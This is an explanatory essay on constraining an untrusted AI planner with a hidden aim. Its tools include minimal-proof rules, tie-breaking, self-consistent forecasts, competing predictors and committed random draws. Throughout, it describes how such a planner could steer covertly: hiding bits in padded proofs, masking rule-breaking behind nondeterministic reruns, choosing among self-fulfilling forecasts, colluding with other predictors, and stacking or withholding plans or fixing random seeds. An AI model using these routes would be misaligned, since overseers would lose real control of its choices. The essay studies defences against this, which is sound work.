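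Checking that a proof is the shortest is much harder than checking that it is valid. A program can check validity by reading each step once, but to check that no shorter proof exists, it has to rule out every shorter text. There are roughly 10³⁰¹ texts shorter than a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. When someone in the thread asked how anyone could be sure a proof was the shortest, the answer was to have the oracle prove that too. A clever argument may rule out huge numbers of shorter texts together, but nobody knows a method that always produces a short proof of minimality.

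If the descriptions are computer programs that print a plan, such a proof may not exist. Some shorter programs may run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever finish and print the plan. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that, for any consistent formal system, there is a length beyond which the system cannot prove that an object has no shorter program. A planner could therefore find the shortest description of a complicated plan and be unable to prove that it is the shortest. People can avoid this problem by describing plans in a limited format with a fixed list of fields instead of a programming language.

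Without proof of minimality, the planner regains some choice. If it can return a proof 50 bits longer than the shortest without being caught, it may be able to hide up to about 50 bits of information in unnecessary steps. One commenter suggested running several oracles and keeping the shortest proof that any of them finds. This limits how much each can pad its proof and still have it chosen, but only if at least one of them searches well and reports honestly.

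### Searching for a rule that gives the wanted answer

Cryptography has well-documented cases of choices hidden behind a rule. Many websites and phones protect their connections with an elliptic curve, an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, with the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Everyone who follows a standard uses the same b, which its writer must pick from an enormous number of values that pass all the public security tests. A writer who secretly knew how to break one in a million of these acceptable curves could pick a breakable one, and public review would find nothing wrong with it.

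Designers try to allay this suspicion by taking their constants from familiar mathematics, to show that they had no room to choose. Such constants are called "nothing up my sleeve" numbers, a phrase borrowed from stage magic. The old hash function MD5 uses the sines of the whole numbers from 1 to 64, and its successor SHA-1 uses the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10.

*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) showed how little this guarantees by manipulating such a choice. The paper is a satire, written as advice to a saboteur named Jerry. Bernstein and colleagues decided in advance that the string BADA55, which is a valid number in hexadecimal (base-16) notation, would stand for a secret weakness. They then looked for a natural-sounding rule that would produce a secure curve with BADA55 somewhere in one of its coefficients, which happens by chance in about one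 in 2¹⁷ (131,000) curves.

The rule they published starts from cos(1), combines it with a counter, applies the hash function SHA3-512 and counts upwards until it reaches the first secure curve. Each part has a respectable justification. Other designers had already used sin(1), for example, and SHA3-512 was the newest standard at its highest security level. But they had found this rule by trying about 2²⁰, or a million, of them. These are the options they combined:

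| Decision | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical constant (17, and their reciprocals) | about 34 | 5.1 |
| Hash function | 10 | 3.3 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 | 3.2 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 | 2.6 |
| Byte order | 2 | 1.0 |
| How to derive the two coefficients | 8 | 3.0 |
| Where to start reading the constant's digits | about 2 | 1.0 |
| Rounding or cutting off the last digit | about 1.5 | 0.6 |

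The options multiply to about 880,000 combinations, or 19.7 bits, although no single decision contributes much more than 5 bits. Fractional counts are averages, since some options give the same result for some constants. Bernstein and colleagues say that people who see one finished procedure usually notice only a few of these decisions and can't believe there could be a million alternatives.

Johannes Merkle, who had worked on a rival set of curves, objected that cos(1) was an arbitrary choice and that π and e were far more prominent. The group, which called itself the BADA55 Research Team, then released a second curve, based on e, that also contained BADA55.

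Choosing the smallest number that passes the tests, which is close to the "first in a fixed order" rule for plans, still leaves room for manipulation. The paper finds hundreds of thousands of plausible variations on a Microsoft procedure of this kind, enough for someone choosing among them to target a weakness that affects one curve in 100,000.

The planner in the running example needs only 7 bits of steering to serve its hidden aim, so 20 bits of choice over the tie-breaking rule would be more than enough. Using the same rule for many tasks makes steering much harder, because the planner would need about 7 bits for each task it wanted to control. Twenty bits would cover two tasks but not quite three. The planner would also have to foresee those tasks when it chose the rule. It is safer still if, before the planner sees any task, people adopt a rule that already exists for another purpose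 and publish it as a program.

### Where the American seeds came from

The elliptic curves that the US government standardized in 2000 had a different safeguard. Each came with a 160-bit seed, and hashing the seed determined the curve's coefficient b. Anyone could check that b followed from the seed, but not how the seed had been chosen. The BADA55 Research Team exploited this by generating about 2⁵⁰ curves from different seeds, which took two days on 41 graphics processors. They then picked out three secure curves whose b begins with BADA55EC, a property of one curve in four billion.

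The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the American seeds without explanation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, hashed a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. In October 2026, a team at Anthropic used the company's AI model, Claude, to find that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock.

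*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes rewriting the procedure and reproducing the seeds. The program takes the time in seconds, feeds it to the standard generator drand48, and tries each successive group of 20 bytes as a seed until one gives a valid curve. For the curve P-256, the time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the program found the seed on its 1,842nd try.

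This limits how much the NSA could have steered the outcome. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency could have picked any of those seconds, and then any of the first 16 valid seeds, it would have had about a billion options, or just under 30 bits. Under the best-known theory of how it could have planted a weak curve, it would have needed 70 bits.

Part of the procedure is still unexplained. The program should have stopped at the first valid seed, but about half of the valid seeds never became published curves. P-256, for example, came from the second valid seed of its run. Valsorda suggests that a bug may have rejected valid seeds, and allows for this by counting 16 candidates instead of one.

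Thirty bits would still have been enough to find a curve with a weakness that affects one in a billion, so the discovery doesn't completely rule out steering. But a weakness that common would affect an astronomical number of curves, and cryptographers have studied the curves for more than 25 years without finding such a weakness. The NSA could have prevented the argument by publishing its program and announcing the starting time in advance.

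### Checking the choice by running it again

A published rule helps only if someone runs it to check the output. The German consortium Brainpool based its curves on the digits of e because it distrusted the unexplained American seeds. When Bernstein and colleagues followed Brainpool's written procedure, they found that it didn't produce any of the standard's curves below 512 bits. A slightly different procedure, which Brainpool published a few years after the standard, did produce them. The mismatch may have been an innocent mistake, but the researchers found no public mention of it.

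A rerun is only informative if the same input gives the same output. Sorting and hashing meet this condition easily, but a language model often doesn't, even when its operator turns off all deliberate randomness. A model writes text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always gets the same reply.

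The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Then (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, since each 4 is lost to rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Servers process many users' prompts in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. A user can therefore get a different reply to the same prompt depending on how many other people are using the system.

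The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model choosing the next word after "sugar, flour, and" in a recipe. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" has 0.499, a small rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may change. The paper cites tests in which accuracy on the same tasks varied by more than ten percentage points between runs at temperature zero. New hardware, new software and unannounced model updates can also change the output.

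An untrusted planner could use this variation to conceal breaking the rule. If honest reruns often produce different plans, a reviewer who gets a different plan the second time can't tell whether the planner broke the rule or a busy server changed the output.

Engineers can remove most of the variation. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and obtained outputs identical down to the last bit. Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes as well. The fixed order rules out some of the shortcuts that make these systems fast. Joshi and colleagues report that newer versions reduce the slowdown, but that users still notice it. The hardware and software versions also have to stay the same, so an auditor who wants to repeat a run a year later needs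 an archived copy of the whole system.

Joshi and colleagues nevertheless oppose making deterministic output the default. A model's most probable reply can look safe while a dangerous one turns up once in several hundred samples, and some reasoning methods work better when the model tries several paths. These are good reasons to sample widely when testing a planner or searching for plans, but they don't apply to the final step of choosing among tied plans, which an ordinary program can do. That program should calculate scores in whole numbers, such as cents, because rounding can otherwise give tied plans different scores before the program applies the tie-breaking rule.

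A planner can have discretion even if its output is reproducible. A planner that favours one manufacturer may recommend it in every rerun, word for word. A rerun confirms that the output came from this model and this prompt, but the model's own preferences may have determined that output. A useful check compares the plan with the output of a rule that doesn't depend on the planner. If the planner can prove that its plan is the one the rule requires, nobody needs to rerun the planner.

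Random choices can be repeatable too, if someone records the seed, which is the random number generator's starting value. Valsorda could reproduce a generator's output 29 years later because the same seed always gives the same sequence.

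## Predictions that change what they predict

A plan usually comes with a forecast of how likely it is to work, and people may act on that forecast. Investors fund a project if the forecast gives it a 90% chance of success and avoid it if the forecast is 10%, and their money affects the result. If either forecast would be accurate once announced, the planner can choose between them without saying anything false.

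When a forecast affects the outcome, a rule meant to determine the plan can still leave the planner a choice. Suppose the rule selects the plan with the highest forecast probability of success. Plan B succeeds 50% of the time regardless of its forecast. Plan A succeeds 90% of the time if the planner announces 90%, and 10% of the time if the planner announces 10%. The planner can get plan A by announcing 90% for it, or plan B by announcing 10%. Both forecasts are accurate, so a reviewer who checks them will find nothing wrong, but the planner has one bit of choice, which is enough to select the plan.

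### Several forecasts that all come true

A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still right after people have heard it:

P(success | the oracle announces p) = p

Heitzig uses the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. The answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, but 0.8 is unstable. If the oracle announces 0.75 instead, the true chance becomes about 0.74, and if it keeps correcting its answer to match the true chance, the answer falls to 0.1. Small errors near 0.1 or 0.9 shrink with each correction.

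Economists proved in 1954 that if people's reactions change continuously with the forecast they hear, at least one forecast will still be correct after they react. If reactions jump, there may be no such forecast. For example, no forecast of the chance of a traffic jam can be correct if any forecast above 50% keeps enough drivers at home to cut the chance to 20%, while any forecast of 50% or less leaves it at 80%.

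### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's remedy is to have the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. A first attempt at such a rule might require only that the set contain the chance of success after the set is announced. But {0.1} and {0.9} both pass this test and have no member in common, so there is no smallest passing set for the rule to select. The full range from 0 to 1 always passes, but the founder learns nothing from it.

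The actual rule is stricter, because people who hear a set may settle on part of it. A founder who hears "0.1 to 0.9" may believe only the upper half and act on that. Let f(C) be the chance of success if the oracle announces the set C. The rule collects the reactions to every subset of C, including the empty set, which stands for giving no answer:

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The oracle may report a set of values C only if F(C) = C, where F(C) is the set of values that could result when people believe some part of C. This guarantees that the result will be in C whichever part people believe, and that each value in C would result from believing some part of it.

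Several sets may satisfy F(C) = C, but the oracle may give only the least fixed point, which is the smallest of these sets and lies inside all the others. Enlarging C keeps all its existing subsets, so it never removes anything from F(C). The Knaster-Tarski theorem therefore guarantees that a least fixed point exists.

To work it out for the founder, Heitzig has to assume how she reacts to sets. She looks only at the highest and lowest values, and vagueness unsettles her: the wider the range, the more the outcome moves towards 0.40, which is also her chance if the oracle gives no answer. The search then runs as follows:

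1. Start with the empty set. The reaction to it is 0.40, so the set becomes {0.40}.
2. Find the reaction to each subset of {0.40}. The new one is the reaction to hearing 0.40, which is 0.31. The set becomes {0.31, 0.40}.
3. Do the same for the four subsets of that set. Hearing 0.31 leads to 0.23, and hearing both values leads to 0.27. The set now has four members and 16 subsets.
4. Keep going, and add any value that the members approach without reaching. Here they approach 0.10.

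The result is a filled range from 0.10 to about 0.26, with isolated points above it, including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. The search never finds 0.8 or 0.9 because it starts at 0.40 and every reaction lowers it.

The rule also handles the traffic jam. If the chance of a jam is 80% without a forecast, and drivers who hear both 20% and 80% react as they would to one of those figures alone, the answer is the set {20%, 80%}. If a forecast has no effect on the event, the set contains only one probability.

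A range with stray points above it is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers allowing only intervals. A theorem gives a simple answer under two conditions. First, the chance of success must change continuously with the announced number and never fall when that number rises. Second, announcing a range must never produce a result outside the results that its individual numbers would produce. The answer is the interval between the chance if the oracle says nothing and the self-consistent forecast reached by starting there and correcting repeatedly. A computer can find it by following one chain of numbers, which for the founder runs 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and on towards 0.10.

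The founder's example violates the second condition near the top of the scale, but the search never reaches that part, and the interval rule still gives 0.10 to 0.40.

### The price of a vaguer answer

The minimal answer leaves out two forecasts that would have come true. An even-handed variant starts the search from 0.40 and all three self-consistent values, and returns the smallest valid set that contains them. The table compares the answers.

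| Rule | Answer for the founder |
|---|---|
| Minimal, any set that includes its limits | 0.10 to 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40 |
| Minimal, intervals only | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Even-handed | 0.10 to 0.90 |

The even-handed answer is so wide that the founder learns little from it. The minimal answer is narrower, but it leaves out that a confident forecast would have made her likely to succeed. Heitzig defends omitting 0.9, arguing that someone who honestly starts from 0.40 would never reach it, but leaves open which variant is the better standard.

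People therefore have to choose the variant and the family of permitted sets, and, as with any tie-breaking rule, should do so before anyone knows the answers. They also need a rule for comparing sets. Suppose plan A has the founder's reactions and plan B has a 50% chance whatever people hear. Under the interval rule, plan B wins because all of plan A's range is below 50%. Under the even-handed rule, plan B wins if the score uses the lower ends of the ranges, plan A wins if it uses the upper ends, and they tie if it uses the midpoints.

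The answer can also depend heavily on one estimate. If the founder's chance without an answer were 0.79 instead of 0.40, the interval rule would give 0.10 to 0.79. At 0.81, just above the precarious value of 0.8, it would give 0.81 to 0.90. An AI system has to supply that estimate. Heitzig would have a neural network predict the reactions and a separate search program pick the report, so that training rewards the network only for accuracy. But people see only the reaction to the answer they hear. How to estimate the other reactions well is an open question, and a system with a hidden aim could bias an estimate that nobody will ever test. Whoever estimates the reactions can therefore still influence the answer, even though the construction removes the choice among self-consistent answers.

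### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) avoids the circularity with a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. In a small random share of cases, called erasures, people never see the answer, and an automated system later scores it against the real outcome. In every other case, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Since only unread answers are scored against an outcome, the oracle's best answer is the expected outcome given an erasure. That outcome doesn't depend on what the oracle says, so there is only one right answer.

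They tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 with nobody reading its forecast, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast for that company would come true only if it were 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only on the forecasts nobody read.

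The startup founder would hear 0.40, but her real chance would then be 0.31. This is why Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the question's premise is false, so the answer describes the wrong world.

That objection has less force when people want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A 40% chance of a fire if nobody acts is worth knowing, even though acting on it makes the number wrong. The paper also describes a version in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model of the world, so users never have to go without an answer.

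In the original design, erasures have to be real. A hospital that asks whether a treatment will work must be willing to test the treatment when an erasure happens, or the oracle has nothing to learn from. The hospital also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

Commenters on *Contest* describe another danger of long-range questions. One entrant suggested asking the oracle to predict a message that people would write a week later about that week's events. If a hostile AI took control during a week when people received no answer, it could write the message, and an accurate oracle would deliver it. Relaying messages through a chain of such oracles would expose people to hostile AIs from further in the future. The entrant later agreed that people could prevent such chains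 by suspending the oracles for the length of the forecast after each erasure. A hostile AI could still send a message back by the length of one forecast.

### Choosing by written criteria

Bengio and colleagues let the software around their Predictor choose among self-consistent numbers. The software must use explicit criteria that outsiders can audit. These may include how closely a number matches the result of releasing it, and which number carries the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. If no number is self-consistent, the software can release the one that comes closest.

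Matching doesn't settle the founder's case, because 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all match exactly. If the specified harm is the startup's failure, the harm criterion selects 0.9, which is a precise answer and probably the one she would want.

The case for this approach is stronger when one outcome is plainly worse. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent because worried readers withdraw their money. Few people would object to a written rule that selects 10%. Heitzig's construction gives up this benefit for neutrality.

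But the harm criterion relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that biases them can still influence the choice. People also have to agree on what counts as harm, which is easier for a bank run than for a startup with competitors. Heitzig proposes the least fixed point, a criterion that doesn't require judging which outcome is better. It doesn't apply directly, because the construction yields a set and Bengio and colleagues' software releases one number.

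### Scoring rules that reward steering

Developers could instead try to train a predictor so that it has no reason to steer. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting its true belief. One example is the quadratic rule. For a forecast p of a yes-or-no event, the score is

2 × (the probability the forecast gave to what happened) − p² − (1 − p)²

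The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. If it does, the forecaster can also raise its score by making the event easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes this incentive for oracles in general.

In the founder's case, an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 scores 0.82 on average under the quadratic rule. Announcing certain failure brings her true chance of success to 0.05, and announcing certain success brings it to 0.95. Both of these false forecasts score 0.90 on average, the highest score available, so an oracle built only to maximize its score can still choose between ruining the startup and making it succeed. In the bank example, the rule favors a run, because the highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain, which brings the true probability to about 95%.

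Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores higher. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes under the quadratic rule. On average, the best-scoring forecast's probabilities were a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true ones.

For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but it must penalize mistakes much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. If the true chance moves by at most as much as the forecast does, keeping the error below about one percentage point requires the rule to penalize a small mistake about 130,000 times more heavily near a probability of 2/3 than near 1/2. Every rule with such a guarantee provably has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no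 proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Even the special rule gives its highest score to whichever self-consistent forecast assigns the largest probability to the first outcome on the form. If the form lists "run" before "no run", a forecast of a 90% chance of a run scores higher than a forecast of 10%, and if the order is reversed, the 10% forecast scores higher. Heitzig's rule doesn't depend on how the outcomes are labelled.

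Developers can train the system without rewarding it for choosing among self-consistent forecasts. In each round, they hold people's reaction to the last forecast fixed, reward the system for predicting the resulting outcome, and then update the reaction. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to a self-consistent forecast, but which one depends on where training started. In the founder example, training that starts at 0.40 ends at 0.10, and training that starts at 0.85 ends at 0.90. Whoever sets the starting point can therefore influence which forecast training reaches.

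### Making predictors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) instead considers a decision maker who asks for a separate forecast for each possible action, such as "how likely is success if the investors put in €2 million?" Because each question specifies the action, the forecast can't affect the outcome by changing that action. The actions have to be described in detail, though. If the list names a restaurant but not the meal, a forecast can still influence which meal the diner orders.

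Separate forecasts create a new problem, because a predictor can lie about one action to get another chosen. Suppose action 1 brings the desired result half the time and action 2 a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, an honest predictor averages a score of −0.69. If it claims that action 1 works only 20% of the time, the decision maker picks action 2, which is worse but easier to predict. The predictor thereby raises its average score to −0.56.

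Hudson uses at least two predictors and subtracts the average score of the others from each one's score. A predictor then gains nothing by steering towards an event that is easy to predict, because that raises everyone's score equally. The decision maker takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any predictor. If one predictor claims 20% for action 1 and an honest rival says 50%, the decision maker picks action 1 and the liar scores about -0.22. Assuming that all the predictors know the true probabilities, Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker gets the best action and an honest forecast for it, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

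In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson let some models profit from influencing the decision. They became the most accurate about the actions that were chosen, because they pushed the decision maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. It worked faster than simply removing the reward for manipulation, provided the two competing predictions differed. (They came from the same model with different parts randomly switched off.)

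These results cover predictors that try to score highly, but a planner may put a hidden aim ahead of its score. If two predictors share an aim that action 2 serves, both can falsely claim that action 1 works 20% of the time. The decision maker then picks action 2, and each predictor scores zero, as it would if both had been honest. Either could score higher by abandoning the false claim, so further training would discourage this collusion. After training stops, only an honest rival predictor would expose it.

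## Drawing at random from a pool of approved plans

A fixed rule takes away the planner's choice only if someone can show that the submitted plan is the one the rule requires, which may be impossible for a large task. Drawing at random from the acceptable plans doesn't require this proof, because the reviewer only has to recognise which plans are acceptable. In the running example, a fair draw among all 1,024 plans has a 0.78% chance of picking one that serves the hidden aim, whatever the planner prefers.

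The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect candidate plans until a deadline, from several sources if possible.
2. Review all of them and discard any that fail.
3. Merge duplicates and near-duplicates by a rule written in advance.
4. Number the remaining plans, state how a random number will select one, and commit to the list so that nobody can change it later.
5. Draw the number from a source that the planner can neither predict nor influence, and carry out the plan it selects.

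Reviewing 1,024 plans to carry out one takes a lot of work. It takes less to commit to the unreviewed list, put it in random order, and review plans in that order until one passes. Every acceptable plan still has the same chance of being chosen, as long as its place in the order doesn't affect the reviewer's judgment. If 60% of the candidates are acceptable, the reviewer reads fewer than two plans on average. But the reviewer knows that the first plan to pass will be carried out, and can reject acceptable plans until a favourite comes up. This method therefore suits a reviewer that is a program, or a person with a strict checklist.

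### Copies and omissions

Suppose the planner adds 1,024 copies of one of its eight favourites to the list. The copies all pass review because each is a good plan. The list now has 2,048 entries, of which 1,032 serve the hidden aim, so a fair draw picks one of those 50.4% of the time. The planner's chance has risen about 64-fold, which is 6 of the 7 bits of steering it would need for certainty.

Merging identical entries brings the chance back to 0.78%. Writing the plans in a standard form, like the one used for tie-breaking, also catches copies that differ only in wording, but it may miss copies with small real changes, such as a delivery moved by a day.

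Voting theorists have studied the same problem with candidates in elections. They call a voting rule independent of clones if adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't change whether that candidate or one of its copies wins. A two-stage draw can come close to this. Suppose the reviewer sorts the 1,024 plans into 128 families of eight by supplier and site, draws a family, and then draws a plan from it. If the planner's eight favourites belong to eight different families and the planner adds its 1,024 copies to one of those families, the chance of drawing a plan it favours rises only from 0.78% to 1.46%.

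But the families now affect the odds. If the eight favourites are the only plans that use one of ten manufacturers, a draw that picks the manufacturer first selects one of them 10% of the time, even if the pool contains no copies. People therefore need to define the families before the candidates arrive and stop the planner from creating a new family through a trivial difference, such as a subcontractor that no other plan uses.

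Neither remedy helps if the planner leaves acceptable plans out of the pool. A planner that submits only 16 plans, including all eight favourites, has a 50% chance of getting a favourite even with no duplicates. Capping the planner's share of the pool reduces this chance. If it may supply at most a tenth of the plans, and favourites are as rare among the rest as in the whole acceptable set, its chance is at most about 11%.

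### The cost of a complete pool

If the pool contains every acceptable plan, the planner cannot influence the draw by withholding some. *Bias in Planning Algorithms*, a 2024 workshop paper by Frank, Paredes and colleagues, applies this ideal to ordinary planning software, which has no aims of its own. It defines a program's bias as the distance between the probabilities with which the program returns each solution and a uniform distribution over all solutions.

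They prove that a deterministic program is biased whenever a problem has more than one solution, because it returns the same one every time. A program that lists every solution and draws one at random is unbiased. It can do this without storing the list if it runs through the solutions once to count them, draws a number, then runs through them again in the same order and stops at that number.

The time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A plan with 100 yes-or-no decisions can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

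Frank and colleagues also consider programs that return a set of plans, which is what a reviewer asks for when filling a pool. A request for every plan above a quality threshold has only one correct answer, so the program has no choice. A request for the 100 best plans leaves a choice only if several plans tie for the last places. A request for 100 plans that differ from one another by some minimum amount usually has many correct answers, and the choice may extend to the best plans in the set. A reviewer who asks an untrusted planner for a varied set may therefore give it more discretion than one who asks for every plan that scores at least 90. But a planner asked for every such plan would have to prove that its list was complete, which is as hard as proving that nothing better exists.

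One way to measure this bias in bits is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. A planner that always returns the same one of 1,024 plans has a bias of 10 bits. If we compare only whether plans serve the hidden aim, a planner that always serves it has a bias of 7 bits, the same as the amount of steering in the running example. Frank and colleagues argue that measuring properties of plans instead of individual plans reduces bias. Their proof shows only that entropy, a measure of spread, can't rise, but a standard inequality supports their conclusion, because merging outcomes can never increase the divergence.

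Randomizing inside the search, for example by tossing a coin at each decision, takes less computation but doesn't draw uniformly from the complete plans. If manufacturer A appears in one acceptable plan and manufacturer B in 1,023, a coin toss between manufacturers gives A's only plan a 50% chance of being chosen.

*Planning Bias*, by Paredes, Frank and colleagues, shows that sometimes the search never reaches a tie that it could break at random. Their example uses A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. Two equally short routes lead through the same junction, but A* underestimates the remaining distance more on one of them, so it explores that route first. When it later reaches the junction by the other route, it discards the second arrival as a duplicate.

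Tossing a coin between the old route and the new one each time the search finds another route causes a different bias. With three routes, the last one found is chosen half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. Accepting the second route with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/3 would correct this if the search found every route, but A* is fast partly because it skips some.

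The bias is also hard to detect from a program's outputs. The number of runs needed to tell whether its choices are close to uniform grows with the square root of the number of solutions, so 2¹⁰⁰ solutions would take on the order of 2⁵⁰ runs, or about a quadrillion. If a plan may repeat a step any number of times, the set of plans is infinite and has no uniform distribution, so the format must limit plan length. Adding random constraints can approximate a uniform draw without listing every plan.

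### Fixing the list before the number

A planner that knows which number will be drawn can put a plan it favours in that position on the list. Sorting the list alphabetically doesn't prevent this if the planner can still add or withdraw plans. With ten optional plans, it can produce 1,024 different lists. If the plan in the winning position varies more or less at random from list to list, at least one list almost certainly has a favourite there.

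A number that the planner can guess is also dangerous. The American elliptic-curve seeds came from a generator started from the clock. If a planner knew the minute in which such a generator would start, it would have only 60 starting values to consider, one for each second. It could then get one of its eight favourite plans drawn at least 13% of the time by putting them in positions that those values select.

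The list therefore has to be final before the random number exists. If the plans are not confidential, the organisers can publish the list. Otherwise they can add a long random string to the list, apply a hash function, and publish only the resulting number, which is called a cryptographic commitment. This reveals practically nothing about the list, but nobody can feasibly find a different list with the same hash. After the draw, the organisers disclose the list and the string, and anyone they show them to can check the hash. An organiser who dislikes the result could still avoid disclosure by claiming to have lost the list or the string, so an independent party should hold a copy of both.

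Two parties who distrust each other can also use commitments to produce the random number. Each commits to a number from 0 to 1,023. They then reveal their numbers, add them, and keep the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The result is uniform if at least one of them chose at random. But whoever reveals second can work out the result first and refuse to reveal. If a refusal leads to a new draw, that party gets a second chance at the plan it prefers. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol removes this kind of advantage completely.

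The random number can instead come from an outside source, such as a public randomness beacon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one that publishes 512 signed random bits every minute. The organisers must announce in advance the exact minute they will use and how its bits will select a plan, because someone who could choose the minute afterwards would have 1,440 results a day to pick from, or 10.5 bits of choice.

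The beacon's operator might still see or change the bits before publishing them. Another beacon, drand (unrelated to the generator drand48), reduces that risk by dividing control among several organisations, so that a minimum number of them would have to work together to predict its output. Any beacon can go offline, so the announcement should also name a fallback.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, chooses the voting members of its nominating committee in a similar way. It publishes a numbered list of volunteers, names public sources of future random numbers, such as lottery results, and uses a hash of those numbers to select the members.

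This work is wasted if someone can reject the result and draw again. A planner that can persuade the reviewer to reject ten results gets 11 draws, which raises its chance of getting the plan it wants from 0.78% to 8.3%. With 89 draws, the chance passes 50%. A reviewer who favours a plan can do the same without the planner's help. People should therefore raise their objections before the draw. If someone finds a serious fault afterwards, the organisers should record it, strike out only that plan on grounds they wrote down beforehand, and use the fallback minute for a second draw.

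### Why the planner must not make the draw

If the planner is asked to choose a plan at random, nobody can tell from its answer whether it did. An AI system that reports drawing plan 417 could have chosen that plan deliberately. This would be a problem even if AI systems were good at choosing at random, and language models are bad at it.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to pick a word, usually eight times each. "Serendipity" made up 46% of the answers, although the models gave 122 different words in total and 112 of the others were at least as common in ordinary text. When asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time, whereas 31% of people in an earlier survey named it first. Models that avoid the usual answer tend to agree on the next one. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup.

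A pool filled by five planners from different companies may be much less varied than one filled by five people, because the planners may share most of their leanings. The 11% limit above doesn't hold if the other sources favour the same plans as the planner.

Models are no better at choosing random numbers, which they would have to do to draw from a numbered list. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model chose 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It chose 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10, and its coin tosses came up heads 85% of the time. When the researchers ruled out 42, it chose 37 52% of the time. If this model drew from a list of 100 plans, whoever numbered the list could put a favourite at 42 and raise its chance from 1% to 78%.

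Training a model to follow instructions appears to make this worse. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, directly calculated the probability that a model gives each number, without sampling. In all 15 comparable pairs of models, the version trained to follow instructions was less uniform than the original. On a scale where 0 is perfectly uniform and the maximum for 30 numbers is 0.967, one of Google's small Gemma models went from 0.135 to 0.966, with practically all its probability on 17. The trained models also almost never chose the first or last number and largely avoided multiples of ten, so plans in those positions would have almost no chance of being selected.

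Hashing a random-looking string written by a model doesn't make the draw unpredictable. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 1,000 such strings from each of several models, and every model strongly favoured certain characters. Hashing makes the result look more even, but the string is no harder to guess, and someone who knows the model's tendencies can try the most likely strings in advance.

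*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models do much better if they can run a program that generates the number. But programmers often write a fixed seed into their code, and a model that copies this habit gets the same number on every run. An untrusted planner could also fix the seed on purpose, after working out which seed selects its favourite plan. A separate program that the planner can't alter should therefore read the beacon and select the plan.

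### Keeping out good reasons as well as bad

In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, the political theorist Peter Stone makes a general case for deciding by lot. Stone examines the arguments that lotteries are fair, improve people's incentives, and settle cases in which nothing else can. He concludes that all three depend on one "sanitizing effect", which is that a lottery uses no reasons, so bad reasons can't influence it. A planner's hidden aim is a bad reason in this sense.

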